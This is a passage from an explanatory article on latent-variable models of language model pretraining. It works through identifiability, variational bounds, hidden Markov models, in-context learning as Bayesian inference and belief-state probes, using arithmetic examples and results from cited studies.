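# Latent-variable models of language model pretraining on observed text

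## Latent variables, marginals and next-token prediction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, a neural network processes a very large collection of documents and learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The documents mostly leave out how the writing came about, including the steps behind an answer and what the author believed and wanted. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity that helped to produce the data a latent variable. Latent-variable models of pretraining describe what a network can learn about such quantities from the finished text alone. Some researchers model authors, and some infer missing thoughts and add them to web text before training.

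A small example shows most of the theory. Suppose that a collection holds many short documents, each by a different writer and each consisting of "17 × 24 =" followed by a number. Seventy percent of the writers calculate the answer and always get 408. The other 30% guess among ten equally likely values, including 408. No document records whether its writer calculated or guessed. For simplicity, the whole number counts as one token.

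### The next-token loss

Given a prefix, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually occur in a document gives the probability of the whole document, p_θ(x), where x is the text and θ is the network's parameters. Training changes θ to lower the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p_θ(next token | prefix) over all tokens. Tokens to which the network gave a low probability add the most to this sum.

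Gonzàlez I Català, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the standard identity for the average loss:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_θ)

Here p is the distribution that the documents come from. H(p) is its entropy, the unpredictability of the text, which no training can remove. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so the loss is lowest when the network's distribution matches p.

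In the example, 408 appears in 73% of the documents and each of the nine other values in 3%. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.70 bits on the answer. A network that gives 408 a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 1.86 bits, even though 408 is the right answer. Pretraining fits the network to the text, including its errors. Gonzàlez I Català's group drew a similar conclusion about reasoning after testing sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. In base models, which have only been pretrained, the probability of the correct answer did not reliably rise as certainty about an answer grew. The link generally became stronger with later training.

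### What the network has to infer

A generative model is a probabilistic account of how the data came about. In the notation of Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, a review for statisticians, the process first draws the latent variable z from p(z) and then draws the observed data x from p(x | z). Only x reaches the reader. Its distribution, the marginal, is the sum over everything that z might have been:

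p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z)

In the example z has two values, "calculated" and "guessed", and marginalising over them gives

P(408) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the distribution over z once the text is known. If a writer wrote 408, the posterior probability that they calculated the answer is 0.7 / 0.73, or about 0.96. For any other number, it is zero.

So far the network can match the marginal by learning ten numbers, so it doesn't need the posterior until documents contain more than one answer. Suppose each writer now publishes answers to two such problems. Calculators calculate both, and guessers make a separate guess at each. The best prediction of the second answer then depends on the first. If the first is right, the second is right with probability 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.1, or about 0.963. If the first is wrong, the writer must be a guesser, and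 the probability falls to 0.1. A network that outputs 0.73 in both cases is perfect on first answers, but its loss on second answers is 0.55 bits higher than necessary. To remove that excess, the network has to take account of how likely it is that the writer calculates, even though the label "calculated" is never a training target.

The general form of this prediction is the posterior predictive:

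p(next token | prefix) = Σ_z p(z | prefix) p(next token | z, prefix)

This formula weights the prediction from each value of z by the posterior probability of that value given the prefix. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) connects the formula to training. If a hidden generator is drawn afresh for every sequence, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the mixture over generators, and conditioning that mixture on a prefix gives the posterior predictive. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the training sequences already occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule implies.

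Real networks may fall short of this ideal. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, list limited data, limited expressive power, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs among the reasons. They also cite earlier experiments in small settings where researchers can compute the exact Bayesian predictor, and trained networks came to match it.

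In October 2026, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) reported a much larger test in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a 300-million-parameter transformer, the standard network design for language models, on 150 billion tokens of synthetic data. A small random program generated each sequence, and no program was used twice. The network saw only the output, so it could predict well only by inferring from the prefix what kind of program had produced it. With its weights frozen, it then processed Wikipedia articles in six languages, having seen no human language before. Its loss started at the eight bits per byte of a uniform guess and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of context. The experiment shows that training on observed sequences alone can produce a general ability to infer what generated them. It cannot show how close the network came to the exact posterior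 predictive, which is infeasible to compute over so many programs.

A model can sometimes predict well while remaining uncertain about z. Ortega and colleagues note that the predictions converge on those of the true generator as the sequence grows, but the posterior over generators need not converge. Suppose some of the 70% calculate on paper and the rest use a pocket calculator, and both groups always publish the right answer. A model could not distinguish the two groups from any amount of their text, but its predictions would be no less accurate as a result.

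### Identifiability and the length of documents

A latent variable is identifiable if the distribution of text determines it, up to relabelling. (Relabelling has to be allowed because nothing in the text attaches the name "calculators" to one group.) The type of writer is not identifiable from single answers to 17 × 24. Suppose a uniform population has no types of writer, and everyone is right 73% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong values. Its single answers have exactly the same distribution as those of the mixed population of pocket calculators and guessers. A network trained on single answers therefore cannot learn which population wrote them, however many answers it is trained on.

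Pairs of answers from the same writer distinguish the mixed population from the uniform one. The probability that both answers are right is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703 in the mixed population and 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.533 in the uniform one. However, pairs cannot distinguish all populations. A third population, in which 75.8% of writers are right 96.3% of the time and the remaining 24.2% are never right, agrees with the mixed population on single answers and pairs, and differs only on three or more answers from the same writer.

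| Population | One answer right | Two of two right | Three of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always right, 30% right one time in ten | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| Everyone right 73% of the time | 0.730 | 0.533 | 0.389 |
| 75.8% right 96.3% of the time, 24.2% never right | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.677 |

This is an instance of a theorem in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015). The theorem applies to groups of observations in which every member of a group comes from the same hidden component, as the words of a document might all come from one topic. If there are m components, 2m − 1 observations per group always determine the mixture among all those with m or fewer components, whatever the components' distributions are. With 2m − 2 observations per group, some mixtures are not determined. In the worst case, therefore, three answers are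 needed from each writer when there are two types of writer, and nineteen when there are ten.

The worst case is often avoidable. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that fewer observations are enough when the components differ in more ways. If the components are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, three observations per group distinguish the mixture from any other with the same number of components or fewer, whether it has ten components or a thousand. Natural text has a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so thousands of components can be linearly independent. But both theorems assume that the observations in a group are independent once the component is known. The words of a real document are not, so the exact counts do not apply to web text.

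The direction of the result does carry over. A longer document gives more evidence about whatever stays constant in it. The probability that the writer is calculating the answers is 0.96 after one right answer and 0.996 after two, and a single wrong answer at any point reduces it to zero. According to *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024), an infinite sequence fully determines the latent parameter if the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Language is not exchangeable, but *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses the same reasoning as an approximation for aspects of text in which word order matters little, such as a document's mixture of topics. It reports that language models trained on next-word prediction learn such mixtures.

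### Latent variables of different kinds

Whether a writer calculates or guesses is a document-level latent. Like a topic or an author's preferences, it stays the same throughout the document, so each answer helps to predict the next. The working behind a calculated answer is a step-level latent, which underlies only one stretch of text. For example, a writer might get 17 × 24 = 408 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but those two results don't help to infer the working behind the next answer. Longer documents therefore do much less to reveal step-level latents than document-level ones.

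Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, wrote the step-level case as a sum over chains of reasoning. With a question X, an answer Y and unseen reasoning Z,

p(Y | X) = Σ_Z p(Z | X) p(Y | X, Z)

The sum has the same form as the one over types of writer, but Z now ranges over every possible string of tokens.

Machine learning researchers also use the word "latent" for vectors inside a network. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, covers methods in which such vectors, also written z, form during training along with the rest of the model. These vectors are parts of the predictor, whereas a writer's decision to guess is a fact about how the text was produced, whether or not anyone builds a language model. The two can still be related, because a network that predicts well may hold an estimate of the hidden quantity in its activations. In *Transformers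 Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found such estimates in small transformers trained on synthetic data. They recovered from the activations a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process, which is a belief about z rather than z itself.

### Bounds and alternating estimates

The sum over z can be done by hand when z is one of two types of writer, but it is infeasible when z is unwritten reasoning. If a thought is fifty tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, there are about 10^235 candidates. Two standard tools make such models usable.

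The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is a computable quantity that never exceeds log p(x). It requires a distribution q(z), which serves as a guess at the posterior:

log p(x) ≥ average over q of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the result as trading exactness for a bound that is easier to work with. For the text "408", suppose q keeps the original shares of 70% and 30%. The log of the average is log 0.73, or −0.31 in natural logarithms, and the average of the logs is 0.7 × log 1 + 0.3 × log 0.1, or −0.69. Blei's review shows that the gap is the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, so raising the 70% share to 96% closes it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and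 colleagues, 2025) applies the same bound to present-day models, with written thinking as z.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, alternates between inferring z and refitting the model. Suppose a statistician knows how often each type of writer is right but not what fraction of writers are calculators, and starts from a guess of 50%. In the E step, each document containing 408 gets a posterior probability of 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.91 of coming from a calculator, and every other document gets zero. The M step averages these probabilities over all documents. Since 73% of the documents contain 408, the new estimate is 0.73 × 0.91 = 0.66. Further rounds give 0.69 and then 0.70. For language models, Hu's group describe an E step that samples reasoning from the posterior and an M step that trains the model on the text and the sampled reasoning together.

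Neither EM nor the ELBO can supply information that the text lacks. If the statistician had not known the success rates either, EM on single answers could have stopped at any combination that makes 73% of answers right, depending on where it started. A model can also reach the best possible ELBO without using z. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) met this problem in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* when they tried to separate a pretrained model's responses by strategy. The pretrained model already matched the overall distribution, so a version that ignored z was optimal from the start. On algorithmic tasks with known strategies, standard ELBO training preserved the responses and left z almost unrelated to strategy, although the strategies could be read from the model's hidden states. The researchers got useful latents only after changing the objective to put more weight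 on tokens that were hard for the original model to predict.

### Three separate questions

When a language model appears to have learned something about a hidden process, or has failed to, it is easy to confuse three questions: whether p(x) determines z, whether a network can learn p(x) from limited data, and whether a single forward pass (one run of the network from prefix to next-token probabilities) can compute the prediction implied by p(x).

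Identifiability concerns only z and assumes that p(x) is known exactly, but an actual collection is a sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) briefly derives that, on a finite set of sequences, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the observed frequencies, if it can represent them. If the collection has only ten writers and eight of them wrote 408, the best-scoring probability is 0.8, not 0.73. Long documents hardly ever repeat, so a model gets the lowest training loss on them by memorising the collection and giving every other document a probability of zero. Anything more useful has to come from the network's design, its limited capacity and the way it is trained. Relevant data can also be scarce in a large collection. The mixed and uniform populations differ only in documents with two or more answers, so a collection of a million single answers and a dozen pairs has only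 a dozen data points for distinguishing them.

Computational limits remain even with unlimited data. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, constructed distributions where a score proportional to the probability of a complete string is easy to compute, but the probability of the next symbol is very hard to compute because it depends on all the ways the string might continue. Their proof builds on the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a model that does a modest amount of computation per symbol could fit these distributions only if its number of parameters grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Models that generate latent symbols before the visible ones avoid this limit, but the probability of a given text then becomes hard to compute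 because it is again a sum over all possible latent symbols.

These results concern worst cases and growing lengths, and they do not imply that any particular multiplication is too hard for a network. A milder version of the problem arises with 17 × 24. The calculators reached 408 by way of 340 and 68, and a network that has to produce the answer as its very next token must either do equivalent work within its layers or have memorised the result. According to Hu's group, bringing back the latent variable helps when the answer is hard to predict directly from the question, but the reasoning is easier to predict from the question and the answer is easier to predict from the question and reasoning together.

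## Documents generated by hidden Markov models

In the arithmetic example, each writer either calculated every answer or guessed every answer, but a hidden quantity can also change within a document. Suppose a writer works through a long list of multiplications and switches between being attentive and distracted. An attentive writer is always right, and a distracted one is right one time in ten. After each answer, the writer switches states with probability 0.1. The reader sees the answers but not the writer's state.

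A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. The probabilities of the next state and of the emitted token depend only on the current state. HMMs are useful for studying pretraining because a researcher who builds one can compute the ideal prediction at every position and compare a network's predictions with it.

In the example, the ideal predictor starts with even odds that the writer is attentive. A right answer raises that probability to 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.91. Because the writer may switch before the next answer, the probability of attentiveness at that answer is 0.83, and the answer is right with probability 0.84. A wrong answer shows that the writer was distracted, and the next answer is then right with probability only 0.19. If that next answer is right, the probability of attentiveness rises to 0.53, whereas one wrong answer identified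 a guesser permanently when writers never changed.

### Prompts as evidence about a concept

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this ability to the structure of pretraining documents. In the paper's generative model, each document starts with a random draw of a concept, θ, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (HMM). The HMM generates the whole document. The concept is a latent variable that stays fixed throughout the document, while the HMM's hidden states change from token to token.

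Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Suppose that a prompt consists of the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". A predictor that has inferred the biography pattern will continue with "Polish". The ideal prediction is the posterior predictive, with θ in the role of z:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ p(θ | prompt) p(answer | θ, prompt)

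It isn't obvious that this inference should work, because real biographies don't look like the prompt. They rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept. The proof therefore compares the right concept, θ*, with each rival θ through the ratio

p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)

If this ratio goes to zero for every rival θ as the number of examples grows, only θ* contributes to the sum. The delimiter between examples, such as a line break, lets the proof treat the examples as nearly independent, with a bounded error for each. The tokens inside an example provide evidence against θ, and the unnatural transitions between examples can cancel only a limited amount of it. Longer examples provide more evidence, but the bound on the error stays the same.

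The distinguishability condition requires the evidence to be larger than the error. For examples of k tokens, it must hold for every rival θ that

Σ_{j=1..k} KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is the average divergence between the correct prediction for the j-th token of an example and the prediction under θ. The error term ε_start accounts for starting an example in an unusual hidden state, and ε_delim accounts for misleading delimiters. ε_delim is larger when delimiters are much more common under some concepts than others. If each example provides 3 nats (units of natural logarithm) of evidence against a rival concept and the errors total at most 2 nats, the rival's relative weight shrinks by a factor of at least 2.7 per example on average, or about 22,000 over ten examples.

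If the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that as the number of examples goes to infinity, the ideal predictor's top answer converges to the most probable answer under the true task, and its error rate approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve. If some rivals are too similar to θ* to rule out, their predictions are also similar, and under additional assumptions the bound on the excess error shrinks roughly as 1/k.

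The theorem gives no guarantee for a fixed number of examples, and it concerns the top answer rather than the probability assigned to it. It also assumes that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that θ* was among the pretraining concepts.

### The GINC experiments

To test trained networks, Xie's group built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning). Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as a biography might pair Einstein with nationality. A fixed table gives the token for each pair. A concept is a set of transition probabilities between properties. The entity has at least a 0.9 probability of staying the same at each step. The group created five concepts and generated 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each.

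They trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers, based on the design of GPT-2. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens in order and carries a memory forward. The test prompts contained 0 to 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the true concept, so random variation in the answers did not limit accuracy.

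As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table gives accuracy on prompts with 64 ten-token examples and, in brackets, the pretraining loss on held-out documents.

| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% (1.50) | 67.4% (1.59) | 92.8% (1.45) |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% (1.33) | 84.6% (1.42) | 98.4% (1.28) |
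| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% (1.33) | 88.7% (1.43) | 98.1% (1.28) |
| LSTM | 95.8% (1.35) | 95.8% (1.44) | 99.2% (1.31) |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token gives more information about the hidden state. Xie and colleagues also emphasise that, with the 50-token vocabulary, the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one despite having the same loss. This is weak evidence that size helps, since the 95% intervals overlap and the advantage disappears with 150 tokens. The difference is clearer for the LSTM, which with 50 tokens had a slightly higher loss than the 12-layer transformer but was almost 15 percentage points more accurate. Pretraining loss is an average over ordinary documents, so prompts of concatenated examples, which are unusual sequences, hardly affect it. Two networks can therefore fit the documents about equally well and still differ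 greatly in how they respond to prompts.

In-context learning disappeared when the researchers pretrained a transformer on a single concept instead of a mixture, and the transformer got no better with more examples. Pretraining on random transitions, which exposed the network to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, also failed to produce in-context learning. A transformer pretrained on the usual five concepts could not learn five new ones from prompts. This last failure fits the theory, because a Bayesian predictor cannot select a concept to which it gives no prior probability.

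Rearranging the same four examples in the prompt also changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one version of GINC with more predictable transitions, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar prompt format lowered accuracy at first, and that further examples compensated for this.

### Belief states inside a network

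Even a predictor that knows the concept still has to work out the current hidden state. Shai and colleagues use the term belief state for the posterior over hidden states given the tokens so far. Let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities. For each token x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x while moving from state i to state j. After the token x, the new belief state is

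η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

The calculation for the distracted writer followed this rule.

A belief state can contain more information than the next prediction needs. One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both observers should therefore give the next token an equal chance of being 0 or 1. However, the token after that is certain to be 0 for the observer who saw "01", and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 for the one who saw "10". A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information it needs one step later.

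When an HMM has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For an HMM called Mess3, the belief states that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. Shai's group trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities in the belief state, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

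In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the process cannot show whether a network represents beliefs or only predictions. The researchers also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that shows whether the two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief-state geometry appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. The final layer only has to predict the next token, so information about later tokens can drop out before it.

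The states in these experiments are not fully identifiable, because infinitely many HMMs generate the same distribution of sequences. Shai's group expect a network to learn the geometry of a minimal model of the process. Accurate prediction also does not require a linear representation. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without one, so linearity is an empirical finding about networks that learn by gradient descent.

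Each update to a belief state needs the result of the previous one, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this on Mess3. Its attention step, which combines information from earlier positions, starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a correction for each token, computed as if that token were the only one observed. The corrections shrink exponentially with the token's distance from the current position. The sum differs from the true posterior and forms a different fractal, which the rest of the layer turns into a close match for the belief states.

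*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026) extends the same algebra to generalised HMMs and notes that contexts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the whole future sequence.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar processes

Each of these small transformers learned a single HMM during training. A pretrained language model prompted with a sequence from an unfamiliar HMM has to infer both the process and its current state. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 HMM settings without further training. The models' accuracy approached that of an algorithm with access to the true parameters when the process was fairly predictable and the influence of its past faded quickly. The models also outperformed Baum-Welch, the standard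 EM method for fitting HMMs, which converged slowly and often unreliably.

The researchers also tested language models on records of animal behaviour. Given more than 1,000 earlier trials, a language model predicted the choices of mice in a visual task with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an HMM-based model designed by neuroscientists. For rats that had to keep adapting to changing rewards, extra context hardly helped, and the language model still performed much worse than a specialised model.

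Accurate prediction does not show that a model tracks hidden states, because when the influence of past tokens fades quickly, a predictor that uses only the last few tokens does almost as well as the ideal one. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, therefore examined the internal activations of six open-weight models. They used 40 HMMs, 30 of them newly designed, and wrote each sequence as 20,000 letters separated by spaces. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that point, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

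A high R² needs careful interpretation here, because activations also predicted the full HMM's belief states surprisingly well on sequences generated so that each token depended at most on the one before. Predictions were usually better on the real sequences, by an amount that roughly followed the theory. For two of the four HMM families, the probes also recovered more about beliefs than the true next-token probabilities could explain.

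To test whether the models use this information, Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief encoded in the activations with a different one. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief, most strongly when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief instead did not shift predictions towards the same target. This is good evidence that the encoded information affects predictions. However, a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and these alone could explain the effect.

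Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, reached the less Bayesian conclusion that language models use finite-window approximations even where a longer memory would reduce the loss. They also found belief states in the activations, but some of what the probes found had no effect on the output. For an HMM that required a long memory, a probe could read the belief from the first few layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, yet replacing the activations there did not steer the prediction. In the smaller model OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but the interventions failed entirely. Of the practical algorithms they compared, the one whose internal quantities best steered the predictions uses only the last few tokens and learns from the prompt how to weight them.

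The two sets of results are more compatible than the conclusions suggest. A posterior computed from the last few tokens is often close to the full posterior, so a probe can recover much of the belief from a network that never performs the exact recursive update. The prediction results in the study by Balcells's group are consistent with this. For a typical HMM in each family, Qwen3.5-9B was about as accurate as a predictor limited to the last three to five tokens, or the last eleven in the best case. The evidence supports an approximate posterior that relies mostly on recent tokens, but it does not show that pretrained models carry out optimal inference over long contexts.

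### Testing the Bayesian reading

Another way to test the Bayesian account is to check whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must satisfy if it treats the data as exchangeable. After n observations, its prediction for the next item must equal its prediction for any later item:

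p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n)

A model can generate the missing items itself before making the later prediction. This must leave its prediction unchanged when averaged over everything it might generate, because its output contains no new information about the world.

In the example of writers who always calculate or always guess, the next answer after one right answer is right with probability 0.963. If the predictor generates that next answer itself, the answer is right with probability 0.963, and the predicted probability that the following answer is right then rises to 0.996. If the generated answer is wrong, which has probability 0.037, the predicted probability falls to 0.1. The average prediction is 0.963 × 0.996 + 0.037 × 0.1, which is again 0.963.

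The property does not hold for HMMs in general. After a wrong answer from the writer who drifts in and out of attention, the next answer is right with probability 0.19, but an answer far in the future is right with probability 0.55. A perfect predictor of this process would fail the test, so the test makes sense only for data whose order does not matter. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states the same restriction for transformers, noting that de Finetti's theorem, which represents an exchangeable sequence as a mixture over a hidden parameter, applies only if the transformer's own distribution over sequences is exchangeable.

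Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on coin flips with a fixed bias, numbers from a normal distribution, and short text records of symptoms and diseases. They gave each model a set of observations, had it generate many continuations, and compared these with the continuations of a reference Bayesian model.

With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 often did not. Models left that range more often with 100 generated flips. On one set of normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. On the text records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the reference model. In some models, uncertainty about the coin's bias also shrank too slowly as observations increased.

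These results rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, at least for these models. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been instruction-tuned, which the researchers suggest may explain why they did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips. Second, the theory of pretraining predicts a posterior predictive for the training text, and a list of coin flips on the web need not be exchangeable. Whoever wrote the list may have invented the flips and avoided long runs, or the list may end and give way to a discussion of the results. A perfect model of web text would allow for these possibilities, so it could fail the martingale test.

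Small errors also build up over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck et al. therefore focused on short continuations.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much the departures cost. Their measure is a predictor's average extra loss compared with a Bayesian reference model. For data whose order should not matter, it splits into two parts:

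average extra loss of a single order = extra loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of order sensitivity

The last term is never negative, and it is zero if the model ignores order.

They measured how much order sensitivity increases the loss of Qwen2.5 models. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. They mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid extreme penalties. The effect was also small on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212. Much of the sensitivity comes from positional encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each token. Small transformers trained without it gave the same prediction for every order, up to rounding error.

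A low loss after 256 flips is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because counting frequencies gives nearly the same predictions by then. The two methods differ when there are few observations, because a pure frequency counter gives zero probability to any symbol it has not yet seen, while a Bayesian predictor gives it some. After a single example with four possible symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency count. This is stronger evidence for Bayesian inference than the low loss. But Chlon and colleagues score predictions of supplied data, so their results do not resolve the problem that Falck's group found when models continue from their own output.

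Other researchers have tried to correct departures from Bayesian behaviour or use them as a measure. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats Bayesian behaviour as an approximation that breaks down in long generations, so its method encourages predictions that do not depend on order and filters out non-Bayesian samples. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to the same question, which avoids assuming exchangeability.

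*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to written reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner's expected change in belief is zero before it sees the evidence, so its starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. The score detects what the paper calls belief entrenchment, in which strong initial beliefs tend to become stronger whatever the evidence.

### From synthetic sources to web text

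The theory formally covers web text, because an HMM can represent any source of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states and its statistics may change over time, as Shai and colleagues point out. But nobody can compute the ideal belief states for such a model and compare a network with them. A belief state for natural language would also have far more dimensions than a network's residual stream, so any network must compress it. Experiments with three to five hidden states cannot show what the compression preserves.

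The role of concepts carries over more directly, except that the GINC transformer failed on new concepts, whereas pretrained language models could predict HMMs that researchers had only just designed. A likely reason is that GINC contained only five concepts, while web text contains an enormous number of patterns, many of them specific to one document. The transformer that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on a constant stream of new random programs also adapted to unfamiliar sources. Varied training data may teach a network a general way of inferring sources, rather than only how to choose among five known concepts. No experiment has yet tested this by varying the number of concepts in natural text.

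There is a little direct evidence from natural language. Xie's group tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage. If the whole text of an example provides evidence about the concept, longer examples should help even when the test passages are short. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of the long ones gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt alone did not help. The result agrees with the theory, but a difference of about one percentage point could have other causes.

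The distinction between a fixed concept and changing states may also apply to the people who write web text. Shai's group propose treating different users in the training data as separate components of one large process. A network would then have to infer from the prefix both which component is producing the text and what state that component is in.

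## Authors whose beliefs and preferences are not stated

The writers in the arithmetic examples differed only in how they reached their answers. Real authors also have beliefs about the world and reasons for writing, and they often state neither. Someone who believes that a bridge is unsafe and wants to protect other drivers may write only "Take the other road."

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes such text with the belief-desire-intention model, an account of action that comes from philosophy. An author's belief, B, is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and the author's desire, D, is a ranking of possible futures. Together they lead to an intention, I, to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance, U. The generative model draws B and D from a population of authors, then I given B and D, and then U given I. Only the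 utterances reach the training data, so a language model learns an approximation of their marginal distribution:

p(U) = Σ_{B,D,I} p(B, D) p(I | B, D) p(U | I)

To predict text well, a model has to infer something about hidden variables, including the author's unstated beliefs. Suppose a text begins, "Here is the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient." Few authors believe this, and it is presumably false, but the model still has to estimate what else such an author is likely to believe in order to predict the next words.

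Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the generated text as an author's real mental states affect their writing. Andreas acknowledges that the generative model is a simplification, because people write some text without any particular intention and machines write some text too.

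### An encyclopedia with three types of author

Andreas first tested the claims on an artificial encyclopedia. Type-A authors believe one set of propositions, type-B authors believe a different set, and type-O authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. The three types are equally common. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM with 512 dimensions on them, without labeling who wrote each one.

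If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, then after one proposition from set A, the author is of type A with probability 2/3 and of type O with probability 1/3. The ideal prediction is therefore that the next proposition comes from set A with probability 0.83. After five propositions from set A, the probability that the next one does too is 0.985. If the next one instead comes from set B, the author must be of type O, and the probability drops to 0.5.

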